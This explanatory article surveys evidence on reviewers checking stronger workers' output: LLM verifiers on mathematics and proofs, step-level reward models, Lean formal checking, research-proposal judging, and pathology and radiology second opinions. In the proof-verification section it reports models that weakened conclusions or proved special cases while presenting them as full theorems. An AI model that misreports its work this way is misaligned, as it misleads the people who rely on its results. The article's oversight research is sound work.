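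The same model fails on open-ended mathematics. Two wrong answers rarely coincide when any number is possible, so a reviewer who only compared answers would catch nearly every error, whoever the worker was. A catch rate of 17% is far lower, so reviewers of strong workers' solutions must often either make the same mistake independently or accept it by following the worker's argument, as Qwen2.5-72B seems to have done with the primes.

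### What a stronger reviewer adds

Zhou and colleagues compared reviewers by balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct solutions accepted. It equals ½ + (c − f)/2, where c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate, so a reviewer who flags at random scores 50%. Across all problems, reviewers' balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with their solving ability. The relationship looks different when the problems are split by difficulty. The figures in the last column are approximate.

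| Average solve rate | Relation between solving and reviewing | Example from mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, 10–30% | In mathematics, balanced accuracy levels off at about 65%; in the other subjects it hardly rises at all | On problems with a 20–30% solve rate, Qwen3-32B solves 60% and Qwen2.5-72B solves 40%, but both score 70% as reviewers |
| Medium, 40–50% | Steady rise, with a correlation above 0.9 | A reviewer who solves 80% scores 75%, and one who solves 50% scores 70% |
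| Easy, 80–90% | Steady rise up to a pass rate of about 90%, then a steep one | On problems with a solve rate above 90%, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly everything but differ by 10 points as reviewers |

The medium problems come closest to the common assumption that a better solver is a better reviewer. Even there, 30 more points of solving skill go with only about 5 more points of balanced accuracy. This makes the levelling-off on hard problems less surprising, because at the same rate Qwen3-32B's 20-point lead over Qwen2.5-72B would add about 3 points of balanced accuracy, which is easy to miss.

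Zhou and colleagues attribute the plateau to the fact that no reviewer was skilled enough to judge hard problems reliably. Even the best reviewer solved no more than about 60% of them. On easy problems, every good model has a pass rate near the top, so the pass rate no longer distinguishes the reviewers. They differ instead in whether they notice a subtle error in someone else's reasoning, and being able to solve the problem doesn't guarantee that.

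A stronger reviewer is worth paying for only in some conditions. Zhou and colleagues compared the verifier gains from GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Their gains were closest on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and with strong workers. The small reviewer can replace the large one in these conditions, but mostly because neither helped much, with gains of about 10 points at most. In language reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B even caught more of the strongest worker's errors than GPT-4o did, although both caught fewer than half. GPT-4o still had a slight overall lead there because it accepted more right answers.

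Testing reviewers on problems with known answers is a better guide to choosing one than comparing model sizes. Zhou and colleagues measured both reviewers' balanced accuracy on half of the problems, then compared their filtering results on the other half. The cheaper reviewer filtered nearly as well as GPT-4o when the accuracy gap on the first half was small, but GPT-4o was clearly better when the gap was large.

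Difficulty can also be estimated without an answer key. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B answer each problem eight times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all eight agree and highest when all eight differ. Sorting the problems by this estimate gave the same patterns as sorting them by the true solve rate.

### Tests with newer models

Much stronger models have since replaced the 15 in this experiment. Zhou and colleagues ran some checks on a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and on two Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before giving a verdict. Catch rates still fell as workers got stronger, and false alarms still rose with problem difficulty. The thinking models differed only in catching more errors on easier problems. The fall in catch rates also persisted when Zhou and colleagues asked a reviewer to solve the problem first, or to check the solution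 step by step.

More recent evidence covers the reviewer's side better than the worker's. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six reviewers on a set of olympiad-level proofs that language models had written and human experts had graded. The reviewers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger reviewers still have an advantage, but it is still modest compared with the difference in model size.

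Almost all of that advantage came from catching more errors. The small models' miss rate on flawed proofs averaged 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while their false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Zhou and colleagues' data showed a different weakness, false alarms, and the type of task may explain the difference. A proof usually has no final answer to compare with one's own, so the reviewer has to follow the argument, and a weak reviewer can repeat its errors. GPT-OSS-120B repeated an invalid combination of inequalities from one proof and approved it. When another proof left out part of a case analysis, the model supplied the missing justification itself instead of objecting.

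Some of the small models' weakness came from the instructions researchers gave them. Naik and colleagues had a program search for better instructions and found 12 sets that together let GPT-OSS-120B identify all but 3 of 140 known errors, though no single set found more than 108. One set makes use of the habit of filling gaps by asking the reviewer to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Twelve tries give the model more chances to find an error, and these instructions also produced false-alarm rates of up to 37.3%. A more balanced set of 12 reviews, which accepted a proof only if at least 8 approved it, raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one collection of proofs, making it comparable to the frontier models. One strict set of instructions, however, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points, more than twice the difference between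 the best and worst reviewers.

A reviewer that lacks the skill for the task is still a risk, even now that models are stronger. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a reviewer challenges a worker's answer over one or more rounds, and the outcome decides whether the answer joins a high-confidence group. The method works if this group is more accurate than the remaining answers, which happens exactly when the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the high-confidence group was 27.9 points more accurate than the rest when Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed GPT-5.5. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the high-confidence group was 7.1 points less accurate than the rest.

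The paper's explanation for the reversal is that Haiku could only raise a challenge on questions it partly understood, which were presumably the easier ones, where Sonnet was more often right. On the rest, Haiku found nothing to object to and let the answers through, so the lack of a challenge was a sign of a hard question rather than a good answer. A weak reviewer that solves the question itself and compares answers also gives useless verdicts, but because it rejects too much on hard questions.

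A stronger reviewer's doubts were also more informative when the worker stayed the same. *Trust but Verify* had two models review Gemini 3.1 Pro's work on graduate-level science questions. The high-confidence answers were right 97.3% of the time with either reviewer. The other answers were right 90.7% of the time with the light Flash-Lite model as the reviewer and 80.0% of the time with GPT-5.5-pro, so the gap between the two groups grew from 6.6 to 17.3 points. Even so, four in five of the answers GPT-5.5-pro doubted were right.

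### Skilled models judging research proposals

Experts can mark the answers or proofs in all of these tasks as right or wrong. The link between doing and judging looks weaker for research proposals, which can't be marked this way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

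Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of multi-step work.

The models failed partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, which the instructions had told both researchers and models not to do. Baig and colleagues found that on 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions. If its overall score is 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which looks more like a consistent preference for the wrong feature than like ignorance. The order of the two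 proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but it didn't reliably help the other models. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models with any precision.

A disagreement is also less clearly the reviewer's mistake here than in mathematics. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well the models write proposals, so the skill gap between them and Opus 4.6 on this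 task is unknown.

A similar result holds in management research, where quality is judged by a different standard. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked eleven frontier models to sort research pitches into four tiers, and the models barely beat chance. Models trained further on journals' publication decisions did better. For this kind of judgement, models seem to learn something from past verdicts that general skill at research tasks does not provide.

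## What checking every step adds to checking the answer

A reviewer who can't solve a problem may still be able to check someone else's solution, because each step takes less skill than the whole. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, gives the hand-picked example of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The worker, a version of GPT-4, reached the right answer, −√3, in about one attempt in a thousand. The solution applies a chain of textbook identities, such as sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, and most attempts fail because it is hard to see which identity will help. Checking that a given line applies its identity correctly is much easier. A reviewer trained from the same base model ranked a correct solution first among 1,860 attempts, of which probably only one or two were right.

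A model that finds a valid next step 90% of the time completes a ten-step solution only 35% of the time (0.9^10), because it has to get every step right. When the same model reviews a solution, the steps are already written, and it only has to recognise one wrong step to catch a flawed solution. A skill gap measured on whole problems can therefore make a weak reviewer seem less able to check the work than it is.

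How much checking each step helps depends on what the step demands of the reviewer. The doctoral-level experts who labelled ProcessBench didn't have to solve the olympiad problems, but Zheng and colleagues noticed that they still hesitated over single steps when unsure of the right approach. The researchers gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions being labelled, mostly because too few experts agreed. Among the solutions kept from the hardest set, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the flawless ones but only 48% of the flawed ones.

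### Early experiments with step feedback

DeepMind researchers made the first thorough comparison of step and answer feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained two reviewers on grade-school word problems. One learned from whether each solution reached the right final answer. The other, a process reward model, learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. A 70-billion-parameter worker, trained on human-written solutions, then attempted each test problem 96 times, and the researchers used the reviewers' scores to choose which attempt to submit.

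| How the system chose among attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no reviewer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reviewer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reviewer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reviewers helped a lot, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. The last column comes from 200 solutions per method, and disagreement between human raters alone means the 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%. The process reward model also began as a copy of the answer-trained reviewer, so their similar results are less surprising.

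The answer-trained reviewer seems to have learned to check steps. Its verdicts matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the answer labels it was trained on only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where faulty reasoning can more easily lead to a good result.

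Answer feedback worked less well when it trained the worker directly. A worker that learned only from correct final answers got about as many answers right as one that learned from human-written solutions, but 19.8% of its solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the other worker. One solution from the answer-trained worker had the correct number of face masks someone uses in two days, but contained the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

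*Let's Verify Step by Step* found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder competition problems and far more data. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reviewer had rated highly, because each contained at least one mistake it had missed. The finished reviewer scored a solution by estimating the probability that each step was right and multiplying the estimates. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 attempts at each problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. A reviewer trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts each, the step-trained reviewer got 72.9% right, the answer-trained one 63.8%, and the most common answer 61.3%.

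That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two reviewers learned from different solutions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained reviewer replaced the human labelers. New, smaller reviewers all learned from the same solutions but received different labels. Those given a label on every step up to the first error did best at every amount of data. Those given the large reviewer's single verdict on each solution came second, ahead of those given only a check of the final answer. So part of the advantage comes from not rewarding correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and the rest from knowing where the error is.

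The OpenAI paper attributes the DeepMind result to the amount of data. In OpenAI's experiments, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of answer labels, and step labels did better when both were plentiful. DeepMind had step labels for 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as OpenAI. DeepMind's easier problems may also have mattered, although OpenAI found an advantage for step labels at every difficulty level in its test set.

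Even the large reviewer missed errors that looked reasonable in isolation. One was in the problem about Alice and Bob's bags of coloured balls, on which GPT-4o later rejected a correct solution. The worker counted five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one for each of the five colours. There are ten, because for each colour Bob has two balls to choose from. The reviewer approved the solution, which gave 1/6 instead of 1/3.

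### Checking the proofs of stronger workers

By late 2024, process reward models, which are reviewers trained to score each step, were struggling with harder problems. In ProcessBench, a reviewer must identify the first wrong step or declare the solution flawless. Most of the process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested did worse than general language models told to critique each step. Some of the reward models were trained on automatic labels, which count a step as good if solutions that continue from it often reach the right answer. These labels are probably least reliable on hard problems, where solutions with wrong steps often still reach the right answer.

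In 2025, *Hard2Verify* made the test harder by using the strongest workers of the time. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems require a proof, so they have no short answer to check against. The benchmark contains 200 of the solutions, with 1,860 steps in all. Fifty-two graders, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked every step. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review.

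A step counted as wrong if it lacked support or relied on an earlier error, even if its own logic was sound. By this strict standard, 58% of the steps were right, but the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were right at every step.

The benchmark tested 29 reviewers, of which 23 were general language models and six were process reward models. Its main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of right steps accepted. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a reviewer who approves everything scores zero. These are some of the results for single steps:

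| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 5.5% | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1% | 10.5% | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 18.4 |

Weak reviewers failed by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B, the lowest-scoring general model, approved nine in ten wrong steps. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a reviewer needs some minimum skill before steps help it. The strict standard somewhat exaggerates the gaps between models, because a reviewer that misses the first error will usually also approve the steps that rely on it.

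Scores on finding the first error don't have that flaw, but they were low too. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. A good score on older problems with weaker workers was therefore a poor guide to how well a reviewer would do on the new ones. The drop may be partly because strong workers' errors are harder to catch and partly because there is no final answer to compare.

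Noticing that a solution was flawed was also much easier than locating the flaw. GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 94% of the flawed solutions, but when asked directly for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 63%. The difference matters mainly for correcting solutions.

The same data suggest that false alarms cluster. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.7% of correct steps. If those false alarms were independent and evenly spread, about 41% of flawless nine-step solutions would contain at least one. GPT-5 flagged only 14% of the flawless solutions (6 of 42). Part of the difference may be because most of its false alarms fell on correct steps in flawed solutions.

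### Asking for a verdict on every step

A reviewer can look for the first error directly, or grade every step and let a program pick the first one marked wrong. *Hard2Verify* tried both with the 23 general models. Grading every step raised balanced F1 for 12 and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker open model, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The paper suggests that grading each step forces a closer reading, which helps only sufficiently skilled models.

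The published scores are enough to work out the two rates behind them, and these suggest a different explanation.

| Reviewer | Flawless solutions accepted, asked directly | Flawless solutions accepted, grading every step | First errors located, asked directly | First errors located, grading every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 86% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 81% | 53% | 51% |
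| gpt-oss-20B | 52% | 90% | 40% | 42% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88% | 98% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 98% | 12% | 6% |

All five models became more lenient when they graded every step, possibly because an instruction to find the first wrong step implies that there is one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20B improved because they had been raising many false alarms, but they located almost no additional errors. Seed-OSS-36B and GPT-4.1 were already too lenient, so they got worse. Only GPT-5 clearly improved at both avoiding false alarms and locating errors.

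Step-by-step instructions can also make reviewers too strict. In Naik and colleagues' experiment, the instructions that lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points demanded a strict evaluation of each step. With them, most models caught nearly every flawed proof but rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who focuses on single steps may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent gap. The general strictness of the wording could be the cause instead, especially since grading every step had the opposite effect in *Hard2Verify*.

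Longer reasoning helped more dependably. Moving from the lowest to the highest effort setting raised gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. Majority votes over up to 16 short reviews by gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. The paper's explanation is that a reviewer has to read each step in light of the earlier ones, which means that many hurried readings can't replace a careful one. Voting did help small models in Naik and colleagues' experiment, but those votes combined reviews from eight different sets of instructions, which probably made the reviews less likely to miss the same errors.

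In *Hard2Verify*, the three worker models also graded their own solutions. On nearly all problems, a model graded a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* interprets this as a hopeful sign that reviewers may not need to be as strong as workers.

Outscoring the worker is weaker evidence of a reviewer's skill than it appears. A reviewer that approves every step is correct only on the steps the worker got right, so the two have the same score. The reviewer's score is higher whenever it flags more wrong steps than right ones. Suppose 60% of the steps are right, and the reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 3% of the right ones. It then judges about 74% of the steps correctly while missing most of the errors.

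### Errors that no single step contains

A proof can leave something out even if every line is true. In one of the *Hard2Verify* solutions, Claude Sonnet 4 had to deal with all numbers other than even integers, but it considered only those with an odd whole part and a fractional part of at least 2/3. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step, while the human graders objected that the step ignored other cases. To notice a missing case, a reviewer has to work out which cases the proof needs, which is part of solving the problem, so the whole skill gap matters again.

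A short step can also leave out a hard argument. If a proof says that a result follows from a certain lemma, the reviewer can easily confirm that it does, but the lemma may be as hard to prove as the original problem. The same solution by Claude Sonnet 4 relied on a theorem about how the multiples of a number spread out, without explaining how it applied. In another solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at one point and then treated them as equal everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B approved that too. Dividing such a step into smaller ones would help only if the worker can supply the missing argument.

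The worst case for step-by-step review is a valid proof of the wrong statement. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion, or proved a special case and presented it as the whole theorem. A reviewer who compares each step only with the previous one will not catch this. *QED* also reports that a single reviewer who must check the problem statement, the citations, the logic and every step tends to miss critical faults, so it may be better to give some of these checks to separate reviewers.

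Putting the burden of proof on the worker makes it harder for unsupported steps to pass review. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a reviewer model gave each step a cautious initial status and traced the outside knowledge it relied on. The reviewer rejected every invalid proof in a small, hand-picked test set, including some designed to look convincing. But breaking a proof into steps doesn't supply knowledge of the conventions that specialists leave unstated, and the reviewer failed to verify three valid proofs because it lacked that knowledge.

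### Work that a simple program can check

Some answers are hard to find but need no step review. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026) explains that the conjecture says, roughly, that if this determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the model Claude Fable.

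Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that a non-zero determinant is equivalent to the map being invertible near each point. Two points far apart could still end up in the same place. One map that has a non-zero constant determinant and sends two points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that confirm the example. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it formally, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Readers can be sure the map works without knowing how Claude found it, so reviewing the steps of the search would add no certainty.

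The invariant subspace problem also ended with a counterexample, but one that requires a proof. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps some line into itself. The open question was about Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator (a linear transformation that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor) on such a space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

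In December 2026, Anthropic released a paper by Claude that constructs an operator with no such subspace. The paper is only five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). But its claim rules out infinitely many subspaces at once, so a reader can't confirm the result by trying the operator on a few examples, and someone or something has to check the argument.

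Anthropic therefore also released a version in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must follow from explicit rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel can't discover a proof like Claude's, so its skill gap is about as negative as possible. Yet if it has no bugs, it catches every invalid step and never rejects a valid one.

This works because the worker has to supply every detail a human reviewer might otherwise have to fill in. If a proof splits into cases, Lean requires a proof that the cases cover every possibility and a proof of each case. If it uses a lemma, the lemma needs its own proof, all the way down to the axioms. Lean therefore rejects the missing cases and unsupported lemmas that Seed-OSS-36B failed to catch.

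*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof. The rebuilt proof passed three separately written checkers, relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and contained no unfinished parts. The auditors also tested one checker by leaving an axiom off the permitted list, and it correctly rejected the proof. Two 2023 preprints had claimed that every operator covered by the problem has an invariant subspace, and the formal proof shows that both are wrong.

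Such small steps make proofs long. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, begun in August 2026, contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic. No person could review that much text line by line, but two independent programs checked it.

Checking a proof written in ordinary prose still depends on the reader's patience. The same month, Alpöge announced a proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. The paper, written with Claude, is nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid criticises it in Quanta Magazine as very poorly written.

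### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For invariant subspaces, a small difference would have mattered a great deal, because Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class that has lengths but not necessarily angles. If Claude's formal statement had been about Banach spaces, the kernel would have accepted a proof of a known result.

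Go Check Yourself therefore expanded the definitions in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, bounded operators and closed subspaces. The auditors also removed the word "closed" from the formal statement, and the proof no longer passed. The altered statement is false, because a vector and its successive images under the operator always generate an invariant subspace, though not necessarily a closed one.

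Reading a formal statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. The statement can be a few lines long even when the proof has millions, and a reviewer who knows the subject can judge the statement without being able to find the proof. The public leaderboard for Lean divides the work this way. Submitted problems go through careful review before they enter the benchmark, while a program verifies the solutions.

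Outside pure mathematics, the statement also has to match the world. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tests this with games whose rules a model has to learn by playing. Some of the learned rules left out moves that the real game allows, such as a blocked move that turns in place. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 received a valid Lean proof that something was impossible under a faulty set of rules. Rechecking the proof would not have exposed the faulty rules, because every step was correct. Claude had to return to the game and find a move whose outcome the rules predicted wrongly.

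## Medical second readers with more or less expertise

Hospitals check one clinician's opinion against another's because no program can confirm a diagnosis the way Lean confirms a proof. Several studies of this practice compare reviewers with different amounts of training.

*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) used 240 skin biopsies of moles and melanomas. Of the 187 pathologists who took part, 74 were dermatopathologists, with board certification or fellowship training in skin pathology, and 113 were general pathologists. Each examined 48 slides and sorted them into five classes, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas. A diagnosis was an overcall if it was more severe than the class three experienced pathologists had agreed on, and an undercall if it was milder.

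The pathologists worked alone, and the researchers simulated the second opinions afterwards. They used every possible trio of pathologists who had examined the same slide, in every order, which gave about 11.6 million combinations. If the first two readers agreed, their diagnosis was final. If they disagreed, the final diagnosis was the class that two of the three had chosen, or the middle class if all three differed.

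Second opinions on every case lowered the misclassification rate only from 47.9% to 44.8%. Overcalls fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, but undercalls stayed at about 42% because a vote can't correct an error that most readers make. For moderately abnormal moles, undercalls even rose slightly, from 62.8% to 65.8%.

### General pathologists and specialists

The results depended heavily on who gave the second opinion.

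| First reader | Second reader | Third reader, if needed | Overcalls | Undercalls | All misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | none | 6.1% | 46.7% | 52.8% |
| General | General | General | 2.9% | 47.1% | 50.1% |
| General | General | Specialist | 3.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| General | Specialist | Specialist | 3.3% | 37.4% | 40.7% |
| Specialist | none | none | 6.5% | 34.0% | 40.5% |
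| Specialist | Specialist | Specialist | 3.8% | 33.0% | 36.7% |

Review by other general pathologists reduced a general pathologist's error rate by 2.7 points, and review by specialists reduced it by 12.1. But a specialist working alone did as well as a general pathologist with specialist reviewers, with one reading instead of two or three. Zhang and Shrestha found similar results with language models.

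However, a general pathologist with specialist reviewers overcalled half as often as a lone specialist but undercalled more often. Undercalling a melanoma is usually the more dangerous error.

Using a specialist only to settle disagreements between two general pathologists achieved more than half of the possible improvement, 6.8 of the 12.1 points. The specialist would probably still have to read many of the cases, because across the whole study any two pathologists disagreed about 45% of the time.

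Specialists did worse on harmless lesions. Working alone, they overcalled 9.7% of them, compared with 6.5% for general pathologists. When specialists reviewed a general pathologist's slides of harmless lesions, 4.4% ended up as overcalls, compared with 2.0% when general pathologists did the review. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this pattern may be chance, but it suggests that the skill gap can differ from one kind of case to another.

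The specialists' overall lead may partly reflect conventions they share with the three experts whose opinion defined the right answer. The researchers also chose an unusually difficult set of slides, only 10% of which were harmless, so error rates in ordinary practice would be much lower.

### Breast biopsies

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the same method and found a larger benefit for breast biopsies. The study had 115 pathologists and 240 cases. Second opinions on every case cut misclassification from 24.7% to 18.1%. Overcalls fell from 9.9% to 6.0% and undercalls from 14.8% to 12.1%.

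This is probably because most readers were right about most of these cases on their own, which makes a majority more reliable than one reader. The exception was atypia, abnormal cells that aren't cancer. Single readers misclassified 52.2% of those cases, and the rate stayed above 34% under all twelve strategies.

Elmore and colleagues measured expertise by caseload. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast cases a week misclassified 21.5% of the slides on their own, while those who saw fewer misclassified 26.4%. This 4.9-point gap is much smaller than the 12.3-point gap in the skin study. When the high-volume pathologists reviewed each other, their error rate fell by 7.2 points to 14.3%. For breast biopsies, a second opinion from an equal therefore reduced errors more than replacing a less experienced reader with a more experienced one, whereas for skin biopsies the replacement reduced errors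 more.

The largest improvement still came when high-volume pathologists reviewed the work of low-volume ones, as one would expect from a positive skill gap.

### Choosing which cases to review

Reviewing every biopsy is expensive, so laboratories usually have rules about which ones need a second opinion. Many of these rules target the most severe diagnoses. In the skin study, pathologists reported that their laboratories would require a second opinion for 47.8% of the lesions they had called thicker melanomas, but only 10.5% of those they had called harmless.

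Requiring second opinions for only one diagnosis can make diagnoses worse. Piepkorn and colleagues simulated second opinions only for lesions that the first reader had called invasive melanoma. Overcalls fell from 6.3% to 3.8%, but undercalls rose from 41.6% to 44.7%, so the total didn't improve. Among thin invasive melanomas, misclassification rose from 57.2% to 61.8%. The reviewers could overturn a correct diagnosis of melanoma, but they never saw the melanomas that the first reader had mistaken for something milder.

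Reviewing only the breast biopsies first diagnosed as invasive cancer reduced the overall misclassification rate from 24.7% to 23.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Single readers misclassified only 3.9% of invasive cancers, so second readers had little to correct. According to Elmore and colleagues, about two thirds of American pathology laboratories had second-opinion policies, and most of those policies covered new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Laboratories may still have good reason to double-check these diagnoses, because a mistaken one can lead to serious treatment.

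Asking the first reader which cases need a second opinion works better. The skin pathologists wanted one on 43.4% of their cases. Reviewing only those cases lowered misclassification to 45.5%, close to the 44.8% from reviewing every case. The readers evidently had some idea of when they might be wrong, even if they couldn't find the right answer themselves.

### Peers and sub-specialists in radiology

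Radiology provides evidence from everyday practice, though that evidence is harder to interpret. Geijer and Geijer's review separates studies in which a peer reread the images from studies in which a sub-specialist did. Peers usually changed little. In one study, neuroradiologists found clinically significant discrepancies in 2% of 1,000 cases that colleagues at the same institution had read. In another, of 11,094 general radiology examinations, the disagreement rate averaged 4.4%.

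Sub-specialists often changed much more. They changed the interpretation of 41% of the scans of 136 patients with head and neck cancer, and had major disagreements with 22% of the reports on children referred to a paediatric hospital. But those patients probably had more complicated conditions, so the figures reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as the reviewers' expertise. Peers also often disagreed on difficult scans. In one study of CT scans after abdominal injuries, they disagreed with 30% of the original reports, but this changed the care of only 2.3% of patients.

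Two studies in the review come closer to isolating the skill gap. In 1,071 abdominal CT examinations in Norway, double reading led to fewer clinically important changes when the first reader was an abdominal radiologist, and more when the second reader was. In the other study, radiologists checked non-specialists' reports on after-hours body scans. Those who worked mainly in the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the reports they checked, and those with a secondary role there found them in 2.0%.

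A second reader with much more training adds little if the first reader is nearly always right. When neuroradiologists reviewed 1,081 emergency head CT scans, they found four clinically significant errors (0.4%) and ten insignificant ones. Another study, limited to strokes caused by blocked vessels, found significant discrepancies in 0.7% of 560 scans. But when a specialist service reread 506 brain and spine examinations, including MRI, it found major discrepancies in 13%. The value of a specialist's review depends more on how often the first reader is wrong on that type of scan than on the specialist's credentials.

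Double reading by peers can also reduce accuracy. One study used endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera, to check readings of 994 barium enemas. Two radiologists reading together found 76% of the abnormalities, the same as one alone, but they correctly cleared only 86% of the normal examinations, compared with 91% for one radiologist.

Geijer and Geijer suggest that hospitals might do better to send more images straight to sub-specialists than to introduce routine double reading. They cite an estimate that double reading a third of all examinations took up 20–25% of working hours in the departments concerned. The skin study supports their suggestion, but the breast biopsy study is a partial counterexample.

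### Changed reports and corrected reports

Many of the sub-specialist studies treat the second reader's opinion as the truth and so count every change as a correction, which can overstate the first reader's error rate. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists answer a yes/no question, and each is wrong on 5% of cases, independently of the other. They disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases. If the second opinion always replaces the first, half of the changes fix an error and half introduce one, so accuracy stays at 95%. But a study that treated the second opinion as the truth would report that the first reader was wrong on 9.5% of cases.

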